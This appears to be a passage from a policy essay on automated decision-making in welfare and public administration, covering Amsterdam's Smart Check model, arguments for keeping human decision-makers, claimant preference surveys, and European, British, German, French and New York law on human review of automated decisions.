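One reading is that the review worked. The city set a condition, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped when it could not meet the condition. By contrast, the officials behind Robodebt never evaluated their pilots properly before expanding the scheme.

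The other reading is that the review was late and expensive. The residents had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier. Elected councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, when the model was already built. By its own rough estimate, the city had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

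Both readings are fair, because the city faced two decisions. Its tests were a good way to decide whether this model was accurate and even-handed, but they could not settle whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all. Residents objected to the profiling itself, and the city left that debate until it had a finished product. If the city council had voted earlier, the city might have saved most of the money, though the council might also have approved the project.

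The review procedure was probably not the only reason for the city's decision. The childcare benefits scandal had made Dutch politicians wary of such models, and reporters were following this one. Groot Wassink told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot with "enormous bias". A city less worried about publicity might have given de Koning the extra year he wanted.

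Stopping the model also returned the work to caseworkers, whose own needless investigations had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared. If the city never corrects that bias, the people caseworkers wrongly investigate will have gained little from the review.

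### Other systems that ended or changed

American agencies retire many AI systems but rarely explain why. Of the uses that Das and colleagues matched, agencies retired 237 between the 2024 and 2025 releases.

| Stage in 2024 | Matched uses | Retired by 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 543 | 128 | 24% |
| Pilot | 171 | 29 | 17% |
| In use | 584 | 80 | 14% |

One would expect this pattern if reviews weeded out weak projects early, but also if no reviews took place, since many early projects run out of money or supporters. The inventory does not record why a use ended, so nobody can tell these explanations apart.

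The DHS's Hurricane Score, which the department used in reviewing people's cases, is a frustrating example. The department acknowledged that a wrong score could make a person's requirements "stricter or more lenient". Between 2024 and 2025, it removed country of origin from the list of personal characteristics the score used. It also replaced a description of how people could contest the result with a statement that the law precluded appeals. It explained neither change. In July 2026, three months after the compliance deadline, it retired the score along with three other uses. The timing suggests the deadline contributed to that decision, but the inventory isn't enough to confirm this.

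People can also credit the wrong cause. According to the Smart Check investigation, a 2023 exposé by Lighthouse eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend a biased welfare-fraud model. But *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the model, dates its use to 2017–2021. If those dates are right, the city stopped using the model about two years before the exposé, so something else must have prompted the decision.

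The clearest effects of review are smaller changes recorded at the time, such as the variables that Amsterdam's team removed or the wider causes that West Midlands Police added to its knife-crime analysis. In both cases, a committee outside the project team gave the advice, and the public body improved the analysis without reconsidering whether to do it.

### Paperwork, or changes that nobody records?

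De Zwart objected that the city had used every tool in the responsible-AI kit on Smart Check and still "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Das and colleagues warn in their Canadian study that registers could become a "performative compliance exercise". The 32 identical Justice Department answers fit that description well, as does a rights assessment in which nobody measured the errors.

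Agencies can reasonably reply that they lack the staff. In the Avola case, a municipal employee's account suggested that the thin answers came from a shortage of expertise or resources. American agencies often justify AI by saying that their offices are short-staffed, and those same offices then have to assess it. But an office that is too busy to work out how a high-impact system might harm someone is probably also too busy to supervise it. The lack of staff that explains the blank answers is therefore also a reason to delay the system.

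Their other reply is that the most useful changes happen early and leave no public trace, because a team that abandons a bad idea in its second meeting never has a system to register. Nieuwenhuizen's study partly supports this. She found that filling in a register entry, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks.

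Reviews plausibly lead agencies to change systems early, and this is probably the main benefit of many reviews. But an agency that changed nothing can also claim that it made early changes, and so far nobody has counted them. Agencies could provide the evidence with little effort by adding a line to each assessment about what they altered because of it, even if the answer is "nothing". For the American inventory, Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a reason for every reclassification, and keeping old answers visible beside new ones. Giving a reason for every retirement would be just as useful.

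Amsterdam's Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as "out of use" but doesn't give the results of the pilot or the reason the city stopped. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists among the model's advantages that it treats most groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing which applications to investigate.

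## Why keep human decision-makers rather than build better systems?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, the work went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. If the model had instead made half as many mistakes as the caseworkers and spread them evenly across groups, the case for keeping people in charge would have depended on why the city wanted them there.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person can play in an automated decision. Correcting the software is only one of them, and others include giving reasons, taking responsibility, slowing a process down, keeping a service running in an emergency and preserving jobs. Lawmakers who require a person rarely specify the role, which makes it impossible to tell whether the person is useful. The arguments for human decision-makers rely on different roles, so more accurate software would weaken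 some arguments much more than others.

### Cases that nobody planned for

1. Designers build a system from written rules and past cases, so it can miss a fact that appears in neither.
2. For some claimants, such a fact should change the result.
3. A person can notice the fact and allow for it.
4. Therefore a person should be able to decide those cases.

In a medical example from Crootof and colleagues, software estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would adjust the estimate. In the invented housing-benefit office, a tenant who was in hospital when the letter came has a good reason for missing the deadline, but the form may have no box for it.

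*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only when one person took the trouble to look into it. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that if a system lacks a relevant fact, the proper remedy is to improve its data or inputs. Correcting one case at a time may delay that repair.

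Huq is probably right about the long run, but the tenant has rent due this month and can't wait for a better system. Somebody also has to discover the missing fact before a developer can add it, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults. The argument therefore supports letting staff take unusual cases out of the system and report what it missed, but it doesn't show that a person should decide the ordinary ones.

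Progress in AI could weaken this argument more than any of the others. A score with fixed inputs can't take account of a tenant's hospital stay, but a language model can read the tenant's letter about it. If software could spot unusual circumstances more reliably than a caseworker with forty letters to sign, the third premise would be a reason to use the software.

### Choices that the law leaves open

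1. Some laws give officials discretion, meaning a choice between several lawful outcomes, and expect them to use it in the light of each person's circumstances.
2. A model that copies past decisions, or applies a fixed threshold, settles that choice in advance.
3. Therefore a public body should not leave the choice to such a system.

Huq limits the argument by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive reasonably is a standard. If the law ends housing benefit once savings pass a certain figure, a sympathetic caseworker cannot change the outcome. Even a standard can become a set of rules after officials have applied it thousands of times. Officials handled the Dutch families' files, but they believed the law gave them no choice about the repayments.

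Where the law leaves a choice, accuracy is the wrong test, because records show only what officials did in earlier cases, not whether the tenant should have another week. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automation relies too much on what people can count, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Deciding whether it is reasonable to suspend the tenant's benefit, for example, easily becomes counting how many days late she is.

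Huq agrees with more of this than his title suggests. He opposes a general right to a human decision, but he thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, including much of what courts now decide.

His reason was partly technical, because the machine learning of 2020 predicted outcomes and couldn't weigh moral considerations. That reason looks weaker now that language models can write out the case for and against a suspension. But software that can argue a case well still has no authority to decide it, because Parliament gave that authority to officials who answer to elected politicians. This argument would no longer hold if Parliament passed a law giving the decision to software.

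### Someone who can respond

1. Before the state takes something important from a person, it owes them a chance to put their case.
2. The chance is worth little unless the listener can understand the case, answer it and change the result.
3. Only a person can do all of that.
4. Therefore a person should hear the case.

The third premise could mean that today's software is bad at explaining its decisions and handling objections. Better systems would make that false. An office could already let a chatbot accept late payslips, explain the effect and lift a suspension.

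It could also mean that the tenant deserves recognition from another human being, whatever software can do. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that human decisions allow for "mutual recognition" between officials and the people they affect, which gains in accuracy can't provide.

Huq doubts that meeting an official is always so dignified. The official is a stranger who may rush through a claimant's debts and failings or take a dislike to her, and people ashamed of claiming benefits may find an impersonal system easier to face. This is plausible for someone asking how to make a first claim, but less convincing when the office accuses a tenant of hiding a job, because she then has good reason to want an answer from her accuser.

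Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate about AI judges has concentrated on whether their decisions would follow the law and has neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He concludes that replacing a judge with software may involve losses that a count of correct decisions leaves out, but not that software can never properly replace a judge. Keeping a person doesn't always prevent those losses. A caseworker who reads out a score over the telephone and has no power to change the result is no more answerable for the decision than a machine would be.

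### Someone to hold responsible

1. When a public body wrongs someone, somebody has to answer for it.
2. Software can't apologise and mean it, lose its job or go to prison.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

On these premises, a person must answer for the system, but that person could be the official who approved it rather than a caseworker who signs each letter. It therefore doesn't follow that human decision-makers must be kept. Better AI wouldn't remove the need for accountability, since even if a system wronged only one tenant a year, someone would have to answer for that case.

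Pairing a person with software can also put the blame on the wrong person. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable new navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The on-screen notice showing which station was steering was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its other destroyers.

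*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against "scapegoating". The caseworker who signed the false letter about a change of job deserves some of the blame. But his manager set the workload and could have changed it, so the argument better supports having a named official with the power to stop the system than requiring a signature on every file. A signature may even make things worse. Crootof and colleagues cite *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) for the argument that oversight rules can legitimise a faulty algorithm without fixing it.

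### A service that survives a failure

1. Any computer system can stop working, sometimes for days.
2. Tenants still have to pay their rent.
3. Only staff who can decide claims without the system can keep the service going.
4. Therefore the office must keep such staff.

This argument doesn't depend on whether people or systems make more errors. Better systems may even strengthen it, because staff who seldom decide claims themselves lose the ability to do so, a problem researchers call skill fade. The office needs a reserve of staff who can still decide claims, but it doesn't need a person in every decision.

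If the software failed two days before payments went out, five caseworkers could not recalculate 6,000 awards. They could repeat last month's payments and work by hand on new claims and on tenants whose circumstances had changed. To keep that skill, they would have to decide some claims without the software every month. The office would pay for this practice, as it does for fire drills, even though it might never need it.

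### The case against a human decision

Huq, by contrast, holds that the state owes a claimant a procedure that makes few errors overall, but not a guarantee that it will decide her own case correctly. No procedure gets every case right, and the law accepts this even in criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. Huq argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people do when there are large numbers of similar decisions with good records. If a human reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove, the review leaves claimants as a group worse off.

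One source of human error is noise, the unwanted variation between people judging the same kind of case. Suppose two caseworkers each deal with 50 similar tenants who missed the deadline. One suspends payments to 30 and the other to 10. The office's overall suspension rate of 40% may look reasonable, but whether a tenant keeps her rent money depends on which caseworker handles her file.

American judges provide a much larger example. Federal courts had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq compares to a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive six more months. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq acknowledges that a disparity isn't automatically unjust, since judges may have been responding to real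 differences that the guidelines ignored, but he doubts that this explains much of it. He also cites several studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. (How well benefits staff correct software is a question with its own evidence.)

Software can make decisions consistent but still wrong, as Robodebt did. A faulty rule harms every tenant it covers, whereas inconsistent caseworkers harm only some of the tenants in the same position.

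Human appeals can also add errors, depending on who uses them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's correct low grades and win. With invented numbers, the effect on benefit claims might look like this:

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 900 |
| Claimants who appeal | 20 | 90 |
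| Appeals that succeed | 16 | 18 |

Before the appeals, 100 decisions were wrong. Afterwards, 84 people are still wrongly refused and 18 have wrongly been given an award, for a total of 102 errors. On Huq's measure, the appeals have done slight harm. But the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. If wrongly refusing rent money is even twice as harmful as wrongly paying it, the 16 corrections outweigh the 18 mistakes. Huq replies that money paid to an undeserving claimant could have gone to a needy one. That is true of a fixed budget, but less so of a benefit that the state must pay to everyone who qualifies.

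Insisting on human decision-makers can do serious harm outside the benefits system too. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found them at a far lower rate.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Courts could enforce the right, and it would direct effort towards testing the whole system rather than reopening individual cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports the general idea, whether a person or a machine makes the better decision.

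Huq calls the proposal tentative, and its central term, calibration, needs a more precise definition. Statisticians call a score calibrated if, for example, 40% of the claims it rates at 40% risk contain an error. By a similar measure, the invented office's fraud score was equally reliable for both groups of tenants, yet it flagged correct awards three times as often when a tenant had irregular pay. A court would have to decide whether the right requires equal reliability or equal rates of wrongly flagged awards.

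Robodebt supports both Huq and his critics. Successful appeals corrected individual debts but left the averaging rule in place, as Huq would predict, yet Deanna Amato's court case helped end the rule. A right to a well-tested system depends on someone noticing when the tests have failed, and people who received wrong decisions often have the strongest reason to notice. Individual appeals are therefore worth keeping because they provide evidence about the system, even if some go wrong.

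### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment in a way that error rates can't refute:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves under the same laws.
2. A human judge could one day be the defendant, but software could not.
3. Therefore some judgments should stay with people, even if software would make them better.

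They call this quality role-reversibility. A judge who might have been in the defendant's place has reason to think "there but for the grace of God", and a community whose members judge one another is governing itself. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example of role-reversibility is the criminal jury, because jurors are subject to the same law they apply.

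Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that trading places is a means to other ends that a society might achieve in other ways. If the aim is to discourage harsh laws, for instance, citizens who may need benefits one day could vote on the rules the software applies. But voters approve rules in general terms and don't see what a rule does to a tenant who was in hospital.

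*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already argued that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, since mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to. Both positions can be correct, because a tenant may have no right to leniency and the benefits system may still be worse if nobody in it can show any.

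This argument fits a jury better than a benefits office. A caseworker on a modest wage might need housing benefit one day, but a senior official with a secure pension probably won't. Neither is judging a fellow citizen's guilt when they work out a weekly award. The argument is stronger when an office decides that someone committed fraud and should pay a penalty.

Huq also points out that a score based on how many similar claims contained false statements would be just as high if the tenant's claim were entirely true. If the penalty followed the score, she would gain nothing by being honest, so the penalty wouldn't deter fraud. Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision, because most government models make predictions and don't assign blame. It is still a good reason to require evidence about the individual before a finding of fraud, and it would remain one even if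 the score were more accurate.

### Sorting tasks by how varied and how risky they are

The arguments apply to some tasks more than others, so an office needs a way to sort its work. Mackenzie-Gray Scott offers a matrix that classifies tasks by how much they vary from case to case and whether an error could interfere with someone's human rights.

| | An error is unlikely to affect rights, and is usually reversible | An error could interfere with rights |
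|---|---|---|
| Routine, standardised task | AI is suitable and easy to introduce | AI is easy to introduce but may be unsuitable |
| Varied, unpredictable task | AI may be suitable for a trial, but is inefficient | AI is unsuitable |

In the housing-benefit office, telling people when the counter opens belongs in the top left, because the question is always the same and a wrong answer usually means a wasted journey. The chatbot can do this. Telling a tenant how long she has to send her payslips belongs in the top right, because a wrong answer can cost her the rent money. The office therefore has to sort the questions as well as the tools.

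Recalculating an award from a confirmed income figure is also in the top right of the matrix. Mackenzie-Gray Scott considers this the most complex part, because automation bias tends to grow as a system proves reliable. The office could use fixed-rule software, whose errors are easier to trace, and have staff check a random sample. But the task is routine only if the income figure is sound, and Robodebt used averages that were unsound.

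Deciding whether to suspend a tenant who missed the deadline belongs in the bottom right, because she could have missed it for almost any reason and may lose her home. A caseworker should decide, perhaps using software to gather the documents.

The matrix is a useful first sort, but it leaves out Huq's question of how often people get the same task wrong. It would count against using AI for a varied, high-stakes task even if caseworkers made twice as many errors. It also omits whether the law gives the choice to an official. Surprisingly, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Huq both put more faith in regular audits than in individuals to find and challenge bad systems.

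### What claimants and taxpayers prefer

A national survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites, found that most people in Britain were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. That finding doesn't show what they would accept in return for a faster answer. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK to make that trade-off.

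In the first study, 987 Americans, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, compared a public servant who took eight weeks with a program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). On average, each week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points more false rejections. In the second study, of 1,462 people in the UK, each week made up for five points. So people leaned more towards the program when it saved a lot of time with little loss of accuracy, and less as false rejections increased.

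When the program was as fast and accurate as a public servant, the British participants still slightly preferred the human, with an average of 45.4. This fits the idea that some people value a human decision for its own sake, but the preference is weak and may fade, as Huq expects, once people grow up with such systems.

In both countries, people who claimed benefits were nearly six points less willing to accept the program than people who didn't. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Both groups gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half the weight that non-claimants did. A department that surveyed the general public would therefore overestimate how much its clients want faster decisions.

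Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant, having claimed another benefit in the past or expecting to claim soon made no clear difference. This counts against the claim that role-reversibility encourages mercy, because people who can imagine themselves as claimants evidently still misjudge what claimants want.

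The researchers told some of the British participants that they could appeal to a human. These participants believed it, but being told had no statistically significant effect on their choices. It did slightly increase trust, according to *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a summary from the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers work. A human appeal may still be worth having for the cases it corrects, but a department shouldn't expect that promising one will make an unpopular system acceptable.

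Dong and colleagues collected the data for the first two studies in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and for the third in December 2024, so attitudes may have changed since. In the two studies that compared AI with public servants, the program was never more accurate than the official, so those studies can't show how many people would still choose a human over a more accurate program.

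## When does the law entitle a person to a human decision?

Preferring to deal with a person does not give a claimant a legal right to one. In most of Europe, her rights depend on how much the decision affects her and whether an official was really involved in it. German and French law add tests based on the kind of decision and the kind of software. Where these laws guarantee a human, that person usually looks at the case after the software has decided it.

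### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this is a prohibition, which an organisation can break even if the person affected never invokes it.

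The rule applies only if three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision, which the court interprets broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, but an official's signature doesn't necessarily take it outside the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidelines in which EU data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". Third, the decision must change someone's legal position, as refusing a social benefit does, or affect them about as seriously, as the automatic refusal of an online loan does. If software in the invented housing-benefit office suspended payments by itself, it would meet all three conditions. Article 22 isn't limited to machine learning, so it can also cover the fixed-rule software that the AI Act leaves out.

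There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A benefits office can rarely rely on a contract, and consent means little when a tenant has nowhere else to apply. The office therefore needs a law that authorises the automation and protects the people affected. The GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example of what such a law might cover. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

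For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards, but the CJEU has held that they must include the same three rights. For most public services, Article 22 therefore gives people a right to a human first decision only until a legislature replaces it with a right to a human appeal. A parliament can, for example, let software make the first decision to refuse a benefit, as long as the claimant can then ask a person to review the refusal.

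An organisation that automates decisions without a valid exception risks a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million because its software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated others with low ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair said, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber has appealed, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A council that stopped people's rent support in the same way could break the same rule, though each EU country decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

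### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. It told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions.

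The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It therefore didn't matter whether a bank employee had looked at the application, because the score had in effect already decided the outcome and no person had taken part in the scoring.

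The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked. In a February 2025 case, the court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to a person. As Rijo notes, organisations can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. They must put that claim to a regulator or court.

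How far the SCHUFA ruling reaches depends on the facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of what the German court had found about banks' behaviour. In the invented office, the fraud score determines who gets a review, but 60% of reviews find nothing wrong and a caseworker decides each suspension, so the score doesn't settle the suspension the way SCHUFA's score settled the loan. A tenant would have to argue that the review itself affects her significantly, which is easier if the office stops payments when she hasn't replied for a month than if it telephones her first.

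The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a Digital Omnibus on data protection separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which they are allowed. It would also have let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

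Member states soon moved away from this idea. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the move, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change appeared to be gone from an early compromise text. National governments announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's main points without mentioning Article 22. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament also has a position, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

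### Britain's new rule

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. The UK regulator describes this as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

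A British public body can now let software make most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. If the housing-benefit office fully automated suspensions, the tenant could insist that a caseworker reconsider her suspension, but perhaps only after her payments had stopped.

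The rule is stricter when a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. The office would then need either the tenant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relied on public interest, it would also need a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The stricter rule affects many benefit awards because they depend on a disability. But it doesn't guarantee that a person will make the first decision, since a law can authorise the automation. The Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many benefit decisions on a minister's behalf.

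The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The most detailed current test is in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published on 31 March. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

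The regulator must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026), so it will carry more weight than guidance. Until the code is written, public bodies must follow an Act whose central phrase the regulator has explained only in a draft.

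The ICO's draft guidance suggests that software isn't making a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could argue that averaging like Robodebt's fits this category, as it could with Canada's exemption for calculations. The final guidance could rule out that argument by including an example about benefits.

### An official who approves 200 recommendations a day

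Suppose the invented office recalculates all 6,000 awards every spring. Software recommends keeping, raising, cutting or suspending each award, and one official has 30 working days to approve the results. She must get through 200 a day, which leaves two minutes and 15 seconds for each if she works seven and a half hours without a break.

| What the ICO's draft expects | How the official measures up |
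|---|---|
| She reviews the case while she can still change the outcome | She does, if payments change only after she approves |
| She can influence the outcome and has authority to alter it | She does on paper, but less so if every rejection needs a manager's signature |
| She understands the system's logic, limits and risks | This depends on her training |
| She takes the relevant data and factors into account | She can't if the file contains a year of payslips and a letter |

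The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision, so carefully checking 20 files wouldn't turn the other 180 into human decisions. It also expects a record of how the person was involved. Many of the 200 decisions would probably count as solely automated, even though the official approved each one. In an EU country, a tenant could also rely on SCHUFA and argue that a recommendation the official almost always follows is itself the decision. That argument is less certain here because SCHUFA involved two organisations, whereas the office would be using its own recommendation.

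No fixed number of minutes would work as a legal test. Two minutes may be enough to confirm that a pensioner's award should stay the same, but far too little to judge a suspension. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review was inadequate either, because the software might have been right 200 times. In 2019 the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the software and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

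The office could make the official's involvement meaningful by hiring more people. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 200 checks take over 33 hours, so the office needs five officials instead of one. Alternatively, it could accept that some decisions are automated. If 160 of the day's recommendations keep or raise an award and 40 cut or suspend one, the office could give the official only those 40. She would then have 11 minutes for each, enough to read the payslips or telephone the tenant. She would also need to see the reasons for the recommendation and be free to enter a different result.

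The other 160 tenants would still need the safeguards for automated decisions, and would get them, because an unchanged award can be wrong if somebody mistyped the rent. This arrangement is more honest than having someone sign all 200 decisions, and it ensures that a person makes the first decision when the software proposes taking money away.

However, an office has a reason to prefer the signatures. If it can claim that a person was meaningfully involved, it doesn't owe tenants the new safeguards. The regulator has already found employers making such claims on weak grounds. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026), the regulator's report on recruitment found that the human review employers described was often inconsistent or superficial.

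Older public law may cover part of the gap. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026; not Aziz Huq) relies on a 1976 case. The education secretary had ordered a council to abandon its plan to keep grammar schools, without finding out whether the council could select pupils if teachers refused to help. The judges ruled against him because he had not taken reasonable steps to inform himself. Samiul Huq argues that officials who rely on AI must likewise inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable.

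On that view, an office that had never checked whether claims rated high-risk contained more errors than those rated low-risk would have a weak case. But a court would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and the argument is not yet an established rule for AI.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't entitle anyone to a human decision. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

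- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. From December 2027, when these duties start to apply to benefits systems, an office could refuse to buy a tool that gives caseworkers no way to reject a recommendation. But the overseer could meet these requirements by watching a dashboard and opening a file only when something looks odd. The Act is much stricter about identifying people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration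 and border control.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The office must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a caseworker made the decision, so it can help people whom Article 22 leaves out. If the office based the suspension partly on a fraud score, the tenant with the false letter could find that out. She would still need a separate right of appeal to get the result changed.

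### Discretion in Germany, self-learning software in France

Canada's directive ties the human decision to an impact level, but German law ties it to how much choice the official has. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which has applied since 2017, an authority can fully automate an individual decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion over the outcome nor leeway in judging whether a vague condition is met. An authority could automate charging a fixed fee, for example, but not deciding whether to waive it for hardship.

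Social benefits come under a separate rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the claimant provides but the automated process would miss. A hospital stay should count as such a fact. German social law also lets officials decide whether to stop a benefit when someone fails to send documents, which is a good reason to have a person handle the suspension.

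This approach protects people's right to have an official exercise judgement, but gives little protection against a harsh rule. Under a German-style test, software could have issued the Dutch childcare repayment demands without a human decision, because officials seemed to have nothing to decide. The families could have appealed, but an appeal official bound by the same rule could not have helped them.

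France allows more automation, but restricts how the software works. In 2018 its parliament allowed public bodies to make individual decisions by algorithm alone in more circumstances, and opponents referred the law to the Constitutional Council. The council accepted the change in decision 2018-765 DC because of its safeguards. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the public body must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. The person can seek an administrative review, in which the public body can't rely on the algorithm alone. Algorithms that use sensitive data can't be the sole basis for a decision.

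The council added that the public body must understand its software well enough to explain in detail how the software treated the person. A decision therefore can't be based solely on software that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. The ruling doesn't clearly exclude all machine learning. An office could train a model, fix its rules and approve that version, but it would still have to explain each result, which is hard with a complex model and perhaps impossible with a large language model. A simple averaging formula like Robodebt's would easily meet this requirement. A French claimant could take a decision made by such a formula to an official, but only after receiving it.

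### New York and the US Constitution

The US has no general federal law like Article 22. New York's LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally prohibited state agencies from using automated decision systems in public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it and be able to approve, deny or change its decisions. But the Act defined review as oversight and control of the process, so it was unclear whether someone had to read every file.

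The state amended the Act in early 2025, and the amendment mainly covers disclosure of tools used for employment decisions and keeping an inventory of AI. A claimant should therefore check the current text before relying on the original rule about benefits. Older social services law also lets New Yorkers appeal to a human by asking for a hearing.

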